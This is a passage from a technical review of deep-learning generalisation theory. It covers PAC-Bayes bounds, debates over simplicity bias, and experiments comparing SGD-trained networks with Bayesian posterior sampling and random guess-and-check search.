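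So a learner that reliably does well on new inputs must have started with a bias that matches the task. A family of theorems called PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, puts a number on the match. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

### A bound on the average error

Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version for learners that make no training errors:

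−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

- ε is the average error, on new inputs from the same source as the training examples, of functions drawn from the posterior P_B(f|S).
- m is the number of training examples.
- P(S), as before, is the prior probability of fitting them all. Valle Pérez and colleagues write it as P(U) and also call it the marginal likelihood.
- δ is the risk that the bound fails. If we choose the training set at random, the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

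For small errors, −ln(1 − ε) is nearly ε, so the bound on the error is roughly ln(1/P(S)) divided by the number of examples.

Suppose m = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and P(S) = e^−1000. Then ln(2m/δ) is about 12.9, which is small compared with the other term, 1,000. The right-hand side is 1,012.9/9,999, or about 0.1013, so the average error is at most 1 − e^−0.1013, about 9.6%. Here P(S) is about 10^−434, which is far larger than the 10^−3010 it would be if every way of giving 10,000 examples one of two labels were equally likely.

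If the prior gives each of those labellings the same probability, then P(S) = 2^−10,000 whatever the labels are, and the bound is just over 50%, which is useless because coin flips do as well. This is the no-free-lunch result again. A biased prior doesn't help when the labels are random either. Its probabilities must sum to one, so fewer than one labelling in a thousand can be more than a thousand times as probable as the average. Even a factor of a thousand lowers the bound by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

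The bound holds because a bad function is unlikely to fit many examples. A function that is wrong on 11% of inputs gets 10,000 random examples right with probability 0.89^10,000, or about e^−1165. So, on average over training sets, the functions that fit all the examples but have error above 11% have a total prior probability of at most e^−1165. If the total for all functions that fit is e^−1000, almost all of it must belong to functions with error of 11% or less.

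### Published bounds and measured errors

Valle Pérez and colleagues used the Gaussian process approximation to compute P(S) for 10,000 images at a time. They sorted each collection's ten categories into two classes of five, so guessing would give an error of 50%. They also trained real networks on the same images until the networks classified every image correctly, and averaged the test error over eight random starts.

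| Images | Network | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

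The bounds rank the three collections correctly, but they are between 1.5 and almost 6 times the measured errors. The convolutional network's bounds imply a P(S) of roughly e^−1,400 for the digits and e^−6,600 for the photographs, while the average labelling has a probability of e^−6,931. The photographs' true labels are about e^300 times as probable as average, which is barely enough to improve on guessing. As the researchers replaced more of the labels with random ones, the bounds and the measured errors rose together.

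These figures depend on the spread of the Gaussian prior over the weights, which Valle Pérez and colleagues chose by hand for each architecture. When they used the spread measured in networks trained by SGD, every bound rose above 50%. They point out that the prior that best describes SGD may have a different spread from the measured one. They also concede that SGD may favour better solutions than parameter volume alone would.

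In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) tested a related bound in over 1,000 experiments across 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound tracked changes in error well when they varied the data, the architecture or the number of training examples, but it missed the effects of network width and the choice of optimiser. It cannot capture the optimiser's effect because P(S) is defined without reference to the optimiser.

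*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) accepts that a higher P(S) can give a stronger guarantee, but finds that the best PAC-Bayes bounds in deep learning have only limited connections to either generalisation or the marginal likelihood. A poor bound also does not predict that a network will generalise poorly, because a network can do far better than its bound, as in the digits example.

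### Single draws and real training runs

The ε in the bound is the average error over draws from the posterior, so a single draw may do worse. An average of 9.5% could mean that 81% of the draws are perfect and 19% are no better than coin flips.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a guarantee for one draw. Let p be the probability that a random network computes exactly the right function. A single network from guess and check then has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of training examples exceeds

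[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

With p = e^−1000, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this guarantees an error below about 10.1%. The 5% risk now covers both an unlucky training set and an unlucky draw. Bad draws are therefore rare under these conditions, although we can't tell from the guarantee which function a given draw will produce.

Both results are about draws from the posterior. To apply their result to SGD, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD samples the region of zero training error close to uniformly, an assumption they call informal.

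We can work out what it would cost if this assumption were wrong, because the general PAC-Bayes theorem holds for any distribution over functions. For a training distribution that always fits the data, the numerator of the bound gains one term, the average over training runs of

ln(P_OPT(f|S) / P_B(f|S))

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. In the first worked case, if training never makes a function more than a thousand times as probable as the posterior does, the extra term is at most 6.9 and the bound rises from 9.6% to 9.7%. The bound can therefore stay almost the same even when the two distributions give individual functions very different probabilities. A divergence of 1,000 would raise it to 18%. The divergence is much harder to measure on a large problem, because this requires the probabilities of individual functions under both distributions.

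### The missing theorem about simplicity

None of these formulas includes simplicity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that this is a general problem with recent explanations of why networks generalise, including the one by Mingard and colleagues.

Classical learning theory has a theorem about the simplicity of a whole class of functions. A class has low capacity if its members cannot fit arbitrary labels. When the capacity is finite and there are enough examples, the training error of every function in the class is probably close to its true error, whatever the source of the data. The individual functions need not be simple. For example, a class of five very intricate functions has low capacity. The class of curves sin(αx) has infinite capacity, even though it has only one parameter.

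The class of functions is not simple for networks that can memorise random labels, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them. According to the newer accounts, training selects the simple functions among the many that fit. But simplicity in these accounts is a property of a single function, not of a class, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects it to generalisation in a comparable way. They also doubt that there could be one, because how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. In their view, using the word "simplicity" in place of a theorem makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

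Every learner needs a bias that suits its task, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the newer accounts are still worse off than the classical one. They say the classical guarantee holds even if we choose a bad class, because we then see a high training error. A network that fits everything has a low training error even when its bias is bad, so the explanation depends entirely on the bias being a good one.

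The PAC-Bayes bound is a possible answer to this objection, at least in part. It is a theorem, and related results even cover single functions. Mingard and colleagues describe one in which ln(1/P(f)) replaces the logarithm of the number of functions in the class. If all the functions are equally probable, this bound becomes the textbook bound for a finite class.

But these theorems connect generalisation to prior probability rather than to simplicity itself. A prior that favoured intricate functions would have equally good guarantees on tasks where those functions were right. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior becomes a simplicity bias if we give its most probable functions the shortest codewords, so we could even call those intricate functions simple.

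Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss PAC-Bayes in a footnote about bounds based on compressing a trained network, and object that such bounds are tight only when the prior favours functions that fit the data, which is again an assumption about the task. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, 2025) similarly concludes that a PAC-Bayes bound can be tight only if the prior puts enough probability on functions with low error. That probability can be very small. In the first worked case, functions with errors above 10% contribute at most about e^−1054 on average to the surviving probability of e^−1000, so nearly all of it must come from functions with smaller errors. The prior must have given those functions at least that much probability.

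The objection is correct, but one can still use the bound to check whether the bias suits the task, because one can estimate P(S) from the training set alone. A low P(S), as with random labels, indicates that the prior is badly matched to the task, much as a high training error indicates a bad hypothesis class in the classical theory. The bound does not explain why the labels of handwritten digits have a probability of e^−1,400 under random networks, when the average labelling has a probability of e^−6,931.

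### Why real labels might be probable

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify a simplicity bias, each of which could also explain why P(S) is high for real data. The most direct is that the world itself is simple. They cite the philosopher E. K. Chen, who proposes accepting, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. They find this claim too strong in such a general form. The success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but we can't then use the world's simplicity to explain that success without independent support.

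Another possibility is that people make the data simple when they choose categories, collect examples and standardise them. This seems plausible for a collection like CIFAR10, where every image is 32 pixels square and belongs to one of ten categories. It is less plausible for internet text, which people mostly wrote without machine learning in mind.

The remaining option is to give up on a general principle and ask which biases suit which kinds of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a retreat, but it has the advantage that it can be tested. They point to work by Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that natural images have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are good at exploiting. They also cite a later paper by Teney and others, which found that the bias of ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but inadequate for data in tables.

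Ebtekar and colleagues want to keep a general principle, but they base it on accessibility rather than simplicity. Their ideal learner is a version of Solomonoff induction, which gives every computer program a prior probability that falls with its length. In their version, programs may use all the information the learner already has, so what counts as short depends on the learner's situation. They prove that another method can outpredict this learner only to the extent that the method's own code already contains information about the data. This guarantees that the learner does nearly as well as any method one could actually have used, but not that its error will be low on any particular task. The ideal learner is impossible to compute, and Ebtekar and colleagues say the evidence that modern AI systems approximate it is preliminary.

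Buzaglo and colleagues assume that some narrow network, the "teacher", gives all the right answers, and from this they derive a high prior probability for the teacher's function. Suppose the teacher has 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output. The network we sample has the same inputs and output but 1,000 hidden units, and each of its weights and biases takes one of four values, including zero. It computes the teacher's function if ten of its hidden units have the same incoming weights and biases as the teacher's (1,010 numbers), the output weights match the teacher's for those ten units and are zero for the other 990 (1,000 numbers), and the output bias also matches. The incoming weights and biases of the other 990 units can take any of the four values.

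That fixes only 2,011 of the network's 102,001 parameters, so p is at least 4^−2,011. The formula for a single draw requires about 28,000 examples to bring the error below 10% at δ = 0.05. The textbook bound, which counts every network in the class, requires about 1.4 million. The bias here comes from redundancy, since a function that needs few units leaves most of the parameters free.

Nobody knows whether real tasks have such teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues estimated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the error of ResNet50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. It would have about 159,000 parameters, with layers a twentieth as wide as ResNet50's. They note that even if this network exists, ordinary training might not find it.

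A preference for simplicity can lead a learner to a worse answer even when the right one is fairly simple. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model a learner as choosing the rule that minimises the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on the training labels. If one rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than another but saves half a bit per label, the learner switches to it beyond 4,000 examples.

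They tested this by training networks to tell whether the digit in a coloured image was smaller or greater than five. In one setting, the colour was an easy clue but less reliable than the digit's shape. Networks relied on the colour when trained on few examples and on the shape when trained on more. In another setting, each image also carried a small watermark that was a better clue than the shape but required memorising many patterns. The networks used the shape when trained on a moderate amount of data and the watermarks when trained on more.

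The predicted and observed switching points were strongly correlated (0.976), but Marty and colleagues estimated a rule's complexity from how quickly networks learn it, so the predictions already relied partly on how networks learn. In the watermark setting, more training data improved the networks' performance on images like those in training but worsened it on images whose watermarks no longer matched the labels. The PAC-Bayes bound does not rule this out, because it only covers new inputs from the same source as the training set.

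## Comparing gradient descent with Bayesian sampling, 2017 to 2021

The PAC-Bayes bound covers functions sampled from the posterior P_B(f|S), but people train networks with gradient descent, which samples from P_OPT(f|S). Before anyone had measured how close these two distributions are for a large network, researchers had theoretical reasons to expect that gradient descent with enough noise would sample from a posterior, but also good reasons to doubt that ordinary SGD does.

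### Adding noise to gradient descent

Suppose we add a fresh random push to every step of gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)) + √(2ηT) ξ(t)

Each component of ξ(t) is a new draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, and the constant T, the temperature, sets the strength of the pushes. When the steps are very small, physicists call this process Langevin dynamics and use it to describe particles in a fluid. The parameters never come to rest, but after a long enough time the probability density at θ becomes proportional to e^(−L(θ)/T), called the Boltzmann distribution.

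With the right loss, this distribution is a Bayesian posterior. Let L be minus the logarithm of the probability that θ gives to the training labels, minus the logarithm of the prior density p(θ), and set T = 1. Then e^(−L(θ)) is the likelihood times the prior, which is proportional to the posterior by Bayes' rule. If two functions fit the data equally well and one takes up ten times as much of the prior, the parameters spend ten times as long in the region that produces it, so nobody has to compute the volumes.

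For the two-weight unit trained on "(1,0) is +", small perceptron steps did not reproduce the posterior. The perceptron rule stops as soon as it classifies the example correctly, so its end point depends on where it started. A Langevin process with a heavy penalty for the wrong answer would match the posterior, because it would keep moving over the half-plane w₁ > 0 until its starting point no longer mattered.

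SGD is already noisy, because each batch gives a slightly wrong gradient. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when this noise can replace artificial noise. They keep the learning rate constant, so that SGD moves to a minimum of the loss and then bounces around near it. They assume that the steps are small, that the noise is Gaussian, and that near the minimum the noise has the same strength everywhere and the loss is shaped like a parabola.

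For a single parameter, let η be the learning rate, A the curvature of the loss, C the variance of the gradient from one example, B the batch size and N the number of training examples. The long-run variance of the parameter is ηC/(2BA) under SGD and 1/(NA) under the posterior. The two are equal if η = 2B/(NC), so SGD with that learning rate samples from the posterior. With many parameters, A and C become matrices, and one learning rate gives an exact match only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Otherwise, Mandt and colleagues choose the settings that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

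Their calculation concerns movement around one minimum. It doesn't give the probability of reaching that minimum rather than another, which matters most if different minima compute different functions.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, do compare minima. They approximate the contribution of one minimum to the marginal likelihood, which for labels that the network must fit exactly is P(S), by

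exp(−cost − ½ Σᵢ ln(λᵢ/λ))

Here λᵢ is the curvature of the cost in direction i, and λ is the curvature from the prior alone. If two minima have the same cost, but one is a hundred times more sharply curved in a hundred directions, the sharper one's contribution is smaller by a factor of 10^100. Broad minima contribute more because they take up more of the parameter space.

Smith and Le propose that small-batch noise pushes SGD out of sharp minima and into broad ones, with a strength that depends on a "noise scale" of about ηN/B, where η is the learning rate, N the training set size and B the batch size. Too little noise would leave SGD in sharp minima, and too much would keep it from reaching deep ones, so there should be a best batch size that grows in proportion to the learning rate. They trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 images of digits and found that test accuracy peaked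 at a batch size proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that the noise scale matters, but a training method can respond to noise this way without sampling from a posterior.

### Why ordinary SGD need not sample a posterior

Langevin noise is equally strong in all directions and everywhere in parameter space. Smith and Le point out that the strength of batch noise varies with the direction and with the current parameters. It depends on how much the gradients of individual examples differ. SGD can therefore be more likely to end up in some regions for reasons unrelated to their volume.

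Sampling can also be slow. Mandt and colleagues note that the time needed to escape from a minimum is typically exponential in the height of the barrier around it. If crossing one barrier takes e^10 steps, about 22,000, then crossing one twice as high takes e^20, about 485 million. Smaller steps bring Langevin sampling closer to the right distribution but slow it down.

The early part of training is the hardest to analyse. Mandt and colleagues say that their assumptions often fail during the initial search for a minimum, and that little is known in general about SGD's behaviour there. Most of the experiments by Mingard and colleagues also stop training early, after the first pass with no errors, long before a noisy process could become independent of its starting point. They warn that the comparison with physics may hold only on "prohibitively long time-scales".

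Gradient descent without any noise can still sample exactly from a posterior if the model is linear. If the two-weight unit outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ instead of its sign, and is trained until its output for (1,0) is exactly 1, gradient descent moves w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its random starting value. The posterior also fixes w₁ at 1 and leaves w₂ with its prior distribution, so the two agree. The same argument applies to any linear regression whose weights start from independent Gaussians of equal width, if the prior is that same distribution. In the classification version, the two disagree because many values of w₁ give the correct label and training stops at the nearest one.

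In the neural tangent kernel limit, a very wide network trained in very small steps behaves almost like a model that is linear in its parameters. This gives some reason to expect gradient descent and Bayesian sampling to agree approximately for wide networks, but real networks have finite width and are trained in steps of finite size.

### Measuring both distributions

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020, journal version 2021) compared P_OPT and P_B function by function. Mingard and colleagues reasoned that if the two differed a lot, SGD would be an important source of the bias that makes networks generalise, but if they were similar across many networks and tasks, the bias would have to come mainly from the prior P(f).

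In their main experiment, they trained the network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to classify 10,000 MNIST digits as odd or even. The loss was the mean squared difference between the network's output and a target of −1 or +1, and a positive output counted as "odd". They identified each function by the labels it gave 100 test images, and estimated P_SGD(f|S) by counting how often each function appeared among a million trained networks.

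Guess and check would need far too many draws to estimate P_B(f|S) here, so they used a neural network Gaussian process. Each unit in a wide network adds up a large number of independent random contributions from the layer below, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is nearly Gaussian. In the limit of infinite width, the outputs for any list of images have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean is zero, so we need only the covariance K(x, x′) for each pair of images, which we can compute one layer at a time:

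K_next(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)]

φ is the activation function, here ReLU, and σ_w and σ_b set the spread of the random weights and biases. The E stands for an average over Gaussian variables u and v, which have the covariances of the previous layer. For example, if two images produce uncorrelated signals in one ReLU layer and there are no biases, their signals in the next layer have a correlation of 1/π, about 0.32. Random networks therefore tend to treat different images alike, and more so as they get deeper.

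Conditioning on the training labels is then a standard calculation. Let K be the table of covariances among the training images, k the table between training and test images, K_test the table among the test images, and y the list of target outputs. The outputs for the test images are Gaussian with

- mean kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y
- covariance K_test − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

Setting s² to 0.002 lets the outputs differ slightly from their targets, as they do after SGD. Mingard and colleagues drew a million sets of 100 test outputs from this distribution, converted each output to a label, and counted the resulting functions.

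### What the million runs showed

The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The same few tens of functions held 90% of the probability under both methods. Their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average function that fits the training data has a posterior probability of only about 10^−30.

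The agreement is close but not exact. About 23,000 of the SGD runs ended at functions that did not appear in the posterior sample. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior, so SGD made about a sixth more errors. Finding the same functions in both samples is also weak evidence that their probabilities match, since two distributions can cover the same functions but assign them different probabilities.

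Mingard and colleagues then flipped randomly chosen test labels to construct functions with any number of errors, and estimated the posterior probability of each. Of the 2^100 possible labellings of the test set, only 166,751 have three errors or fewer, while more than half have between 47 and 53. A learner that chose among them uniformly at random would almost never find one with few errors. The posterior probability fell roughly exponentially with the number of errors, fast enough that the few functions with low error had more total probability than the many with high error.

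This calculation was rougher than the main comparison. The estimated probabilities of all the functions added up to about 0.1 instead of 1. No one can train enough networks to see SGD reach a function with 50 errors, so Mingard and colleagues can only conjecture that SGD's probabilities fall in the same way.

The 913 functions also provide far fewer than 913 independent pieces of evidence. Most errors come from a small number of hard images, and Mingard and colleagues found that, with both methods, errors on different images are nearly independent. We can therefore predict a function's probability from the error rates of single images. Suppose that three images are hard, with error rates of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the rest are always classified correctly. The function that classifies every image correctly then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336, and the function that gets only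 the first image wrong has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The three error rates determine the probabilities of all eight possible functions, and with ten hard images, ten error rates would determine 1,024 probabilities.

The main finding is largely that SGD and the Gaussian process have similar error rates on the same few images. That might be true of any two good classifiers if those digits are badly written, but a comparison with the neural tangent kernel suggests that this isn't the full explanation. The kernel's mean error was 1.69%, between those of the other two methods, but the functions it found covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability and 77.5% of the posterior's. Two methods can thus have nearly the same error and still find different functions, and SGD was closer to the posterior than to this idealised form of gradient descent.

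### Other tasks and networks

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with clothing images, film reviews and radar signals from the ionosphere. The review classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text in order and carries information from each word to the next. The table gives results for experiments in which they sampled the posterior directly, as they did for the digits. "Coverage" is the share of a method's probability that belongs to functions that both methods found.

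| Task and network | Optimiser | Mean error, optimiser | Mean error, posterior | Coverage, optimiser | Coverage, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Ionosphere, fully connected | Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Digits with 20% random labels, fully connected | SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

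Adam and Adadelta are variants of SGD that adjust the step size separately for each parameter. The digit task in the first row used 100 test images, and the other tasks used 50.

Coverage is lower for the reviews and the radar signals, even though the mean errors are close. For the reviews, this is partly because with only 2,200 trained networks and 26,000 posterior draws, many functions will be missing from one sample by chance. For the radar signals, the posterior sample included nearly everything Adam found, but more than half of the posterior's probability was on functions that Adam did not find.

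For clothing images and a convolutional network with max-pooling (which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch), both methods produced the same function more than 99% of the time. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the comparison covers little more than one function. Adding max-pooling also made the best function found more probable under both the optimiser and the posterior, so the Gaussian process reflected an improvement that came from the architecture.

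The correlation also became much tighter as the training set grew. With only 1,000 digits, the functions in the posterior sample made up about 40% of the probability under Adagrad, another SGD variant.

### What the optimiser changes

The posterior depends on the architecture and the data but not on the optimiser, so if two optimisers produce different distributions over functions, at least one of them departs from the posterior. Mingard and colleagues trained the digit network with a batch size of 128 and the cross-entropy loss. The mean error was 2.63% with Adagrad, 2.20% with Adam, 1.23% with Adadelta and 1.02% with RMSprop. All four distributions correlated with the posterior, but the mean error with Adagrad was more than twice that with RMSprop.

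Batch size had an effect of similar magnitude. Adam's error was 1.13% with batches of 32, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Multiplying the learning rate by four at batch size 512 reduced the error to 2.14% and made the probabilities of the main functions nearly the same as at 128. Smith and Le's noise scale would predict this, since multiplying both the learning rate and the batch size by four leaves it unchanged. With the squared loss, though, larger batches reduced the error, so the noise scale alone cannot be used to predict which functions SGD is more likely to find.

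Training for another 64 passes after the first one without errors reduced Adam's error from 2.20% to 1.73% and brought the probabilities closer to the posterior on average, as one would expect if runs that stop early have too little time to move around the region of solutions.

### When the labels are partly random

SGD and the posterior agreed much less when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. SGD found functions that held 99.3% of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3% of SGD runs ended at those functions. The rest ended at functions absent from the posterior sample. SGD's mean error was 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for the posterior. With clean labels, SGD had done slightly better than the posterior on the same 50 test images, with an error of 2.64% against 3.22%.

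Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker bias in the posterior. Random labels rule out the simplest functions, and the estimated posterior probability then falls less steeply as the number of errors grows. They calculate that with 20% random labels, there are enough poor functions to outweigh the higher probability of each good one.

This explanation doesn't entirely fit the experiment. If the posterior had spread out over an enormous number of functions, SGD's sample could not have covered 99.3% of it. The sampled posterior was still concentrated on relatively few functions, and only SGD's distribution had spread out. The weaker bias was estimated with a different approximation, for a different loss and a larger test set, which may account for the mismatch. Either way, SGD has a bias here that the sampled posterior lacks, and it leads to worse generalisation.

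### Basins and volumes

Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic argument for why a method that follows gradients should find functions in proportion to their volume. Let V_B(f) be the volume of parameter space that computes f, and V_SGD(f) the volume of f's basin of attraction. If V_B(f) is large, V_SGD(f) should usually be large too. The shape of the loss and the details of the optimiser will make some basins larger or smaller than V_B(f) alone would suggest, but if the volumes differ by enough, functions with larger volumes will still generally have larger basins.

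Suppose the volumes of the functions range over 30 orders of magnitude, and training multiplies each one by a factor between 1/100 and 100. On a logarithmic plot, the original and multiplied volumes will still correlate strongly. If the original volumes differ only by a factor of ten, the same distortions can reverse their order. In the two-weight unit, which is an example of this weak-bias case, the functions +−+ and +−− have equal posterior probabilities, but the step size determines which one training is three times as likely to produce.

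The argument resembles the "arrival of the frequent" in evolution, where a population tends to first find the structures that the most sequences produce. Mingard and colleagues think this is a better analogy than Langevin dynamics because it does not require the process to reach a steady state.

The argument does not prove that the distortions are small, and they could be systematic. If training consistently enlarged the basins of functions that generalise well, the correlation could stay high while the average error changed a lot. Mingard and colleagues saw a mild version of this in small Boolean networks, where SGD with the cross-entropy loss roughly doubled the probability of the most likely functions. A factor of two is barely visible on a logarithmic plot, but when one function already has much of the probability, doubling it can remove a large part of the error.

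Which functions SGD finds also depends on the distribution of the initial weights. If every weight started at zero, SGD would not sample from the posterior for a Gaussian prior, whatever volume of parameter space each function occupies.

### Why networks generalise, and how tuning helps

Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from that of how to make a reasonably good network better. They conclude that the posterior explains why every optimiser they tried on the full set of clean labels misclassified only about 1–3% of test images, rather than about 50%, and that the choice of optimiser, batch size and learning rate explains the smaller differences between trained networks.

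They support this with earlier work in which plain gradient descent, without batch noise, generalised nearly as well as SGD whenever it could fit the data. They argue that much of the research on SGD's preference for flat minima is about improvements of a few percentage points, and so does not explain why networks generalise at all.

The evidence from clean digits supports this division. But a "second-order" effect can matter a great deal in practice, as the gap between 2.63% and 1.02% shows. With partly random labels, the optimiser's contribution was no longer small, even compared with the posterior's own error. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser's effect may be larger on harder tasks, where errors are more common.

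### Objections and replies

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the paper, presented the research to a wider audience in the forum post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. Several objections from critics were about how broadly the experimental results apply.

The test sets are tiny because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed. If 100 images take a million runs, 200 would take a trillion. Mingard and colleagues got similar results with a second set of 100 digits, and they suggest multiplying the probabilities from several small sets to estimate those for a larger one. Multiplying them assumes that images are classified independently, which they checked only for functions that came up often.

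Critics also found the agreement unsurprising, because the test images come from the same source as the training images and both methods fit that source well. The researchers replied that it is unsurprising only to someone who already believes SGD contributes little to the bias. That is a fair reply to people who attribute most of the bias to SGD. It is less convincing against the suspicion that any two good classifiers would agree on easy images. The comparison with the neural tangent kernel is a better answer to that suspicion.

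All the tasks have two classes, and most are easy. The paper acknowledges that its results do not settle what happens in large models on complex data. It proposes treating the architecture as the default explanation there too, until someone finds evidence against it, and cites bounds that ignore the optimiser but still track the performance of modern image networks. Those bounds concern average error, however, so they can't show whether SGD and the posterior favour the same functions.

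The Gaussian process describes networks in the limit of infinite width, where the inner layers do not learn features of the data. The reply to this objection was that the Gaussian process is used only to estimate volumes, not to model how training works. This answers part of the objection, but it does not show whether the estimated volumes are right for a network of ordinary width.

The posterior is approximate in other ways too. With the squared loss, the Gaussian process is fitted to targets of −1 and +1, whereas the posterior as defined only requires the right labels. With the cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues used expectation propagation, which replaces the posterior with a similar Gaussian. This method tends to underestimate probabilities, so they multiplied the estimates by a constant to make them add up to one. The constant was 3.59 for the digits, 97 for the radar signals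 and about 115,000 for the film reviews. This scaling preserves the ratios between the functions' probabilities, so those experiments can support a correlation but not an independent match in absolute probability.

To check the approximations, they returned to the small network with seven binary inputs. They drew its parameters at random up to 10^10 times and kept the draws that fitted 32 training examples, which samples directly from the posterior. For all seven target functions they tried, the resulting probabilities correlated with SGD's and were of a similar order of magnitude. The Gaussian process with the squared loss also did reasonably well, but expectation propagation gave values that were far too low for the more complex targets. This is the paper's most direct test of the hypothesis, but it only covers fairly simple targets because random draws would almost never fit more complex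 ones.

One commenter noted that SGD typically stops at the edge of the region with no training errors, while the posterior covers the whole region. The commenter thought this mattered little because in high dimensions most of the volume is near the edge. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, more than 99.99% of the volume lies within 1% of the radius from the surface. The reply was that continuing to train, which lets SGD move further into the region, did not change the probabilities much. Longer training did reduce Adam's error by about a fifth, so the stopping point has some effect.

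### Sampling networks of finite width

Monte Carlo methods avoid the infinite-width approximation by sampling the parameters of a finite network, exploring the posterior through a long series of random moves. Mingard and colleagues note that earlier comparisons had found Gaussian processes to have errors close to those of SGD on standard image tasks, but that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences when they used Monte Carlo on finite networks. A Monte Carlo run may fail to explore the posterior properly, so a difference from SGD can be hard to interpret.

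Izmailov and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which computes gradients on the whole training set and requires much more computation. They found that averaging the predictions of networks sampled from the posterior could give better accuracy than ordinary training. They also found that the resulting distribution of predictions differed noticeably from that of deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts.

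## Random search against training, 2022 to 2026

Guess and check draws random parameters until they fit the data. This samples the posterior of an ordinary network exactly, without assuming infinite width or relying on a long Monte Carlo run that may miss part of the posterior. However, the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of examples, so experiments have used a few dozen examples at most. Coin flips would label 32 two-class examples correctly about once in 2^32 (4.3 billion) attempts, though random networks can do better.

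These experiments test two versions of the volume hypothesis. In the weaker version, a random network that fits the training data usually does much better than chance on new inputs. In the stronger version, it does about as well as a trained network, so the optimiser would account for little of the trained network's performance on new inputs.

### Guess and check on a few dozen images

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2022), Chiang, Ni and colleagues compared SGD with several optimisers that use no gradients, including guess and check. They found that these optimisers reached test accuracies comparable to SGD's on small training sets, and they concluded that SGD's own bias is a secondary effect.

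Chiang and colleagues sorted the networks into bins by loss and compared networks in the same bin instead of comparing plain averages, because two networks that make no training errors can still have very different losses. In the slides for a talk on this work, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, and that their tests on larger samples do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

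Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the earlier result to two choices, one of which was how the weights were initialized for SGD. With each method, they produced 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When every weight started from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiments, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. When the weights started at a standard, smaller scale, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while that of guess and check barely changed.

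The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess and check because these are ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 100 multiplies the output by 100, which changes the loss but not the predicted labels. If the network classifies an example correctly with a margin of 0.2, this raises the margin to 20 and reduces the logistic loss from 0.60 to about 2 × 10^−9. With large starting weights, the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as the network makes no errors, so SGD practically stops while some training images are still very close to the boundary between the classes. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps going and pushes the boundary away from those images.

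The other choice was how to correct the loss for the scale of the weights. Chiang and colleagues divided the network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (each the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). Peleg and Hein accept this for networks of the same shape but not for comparing narrow networks with wide ones. An identity matrix, for example, leaves every input unchanged, yet its Frobenius norm is 2 if it has 4 rows and 10 if it has 100. Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by its steepest slope at any training or test image. At a fixed loss, guess and check seemed to improve with width under the Frobenius correction but got worse with width under the slope correction.

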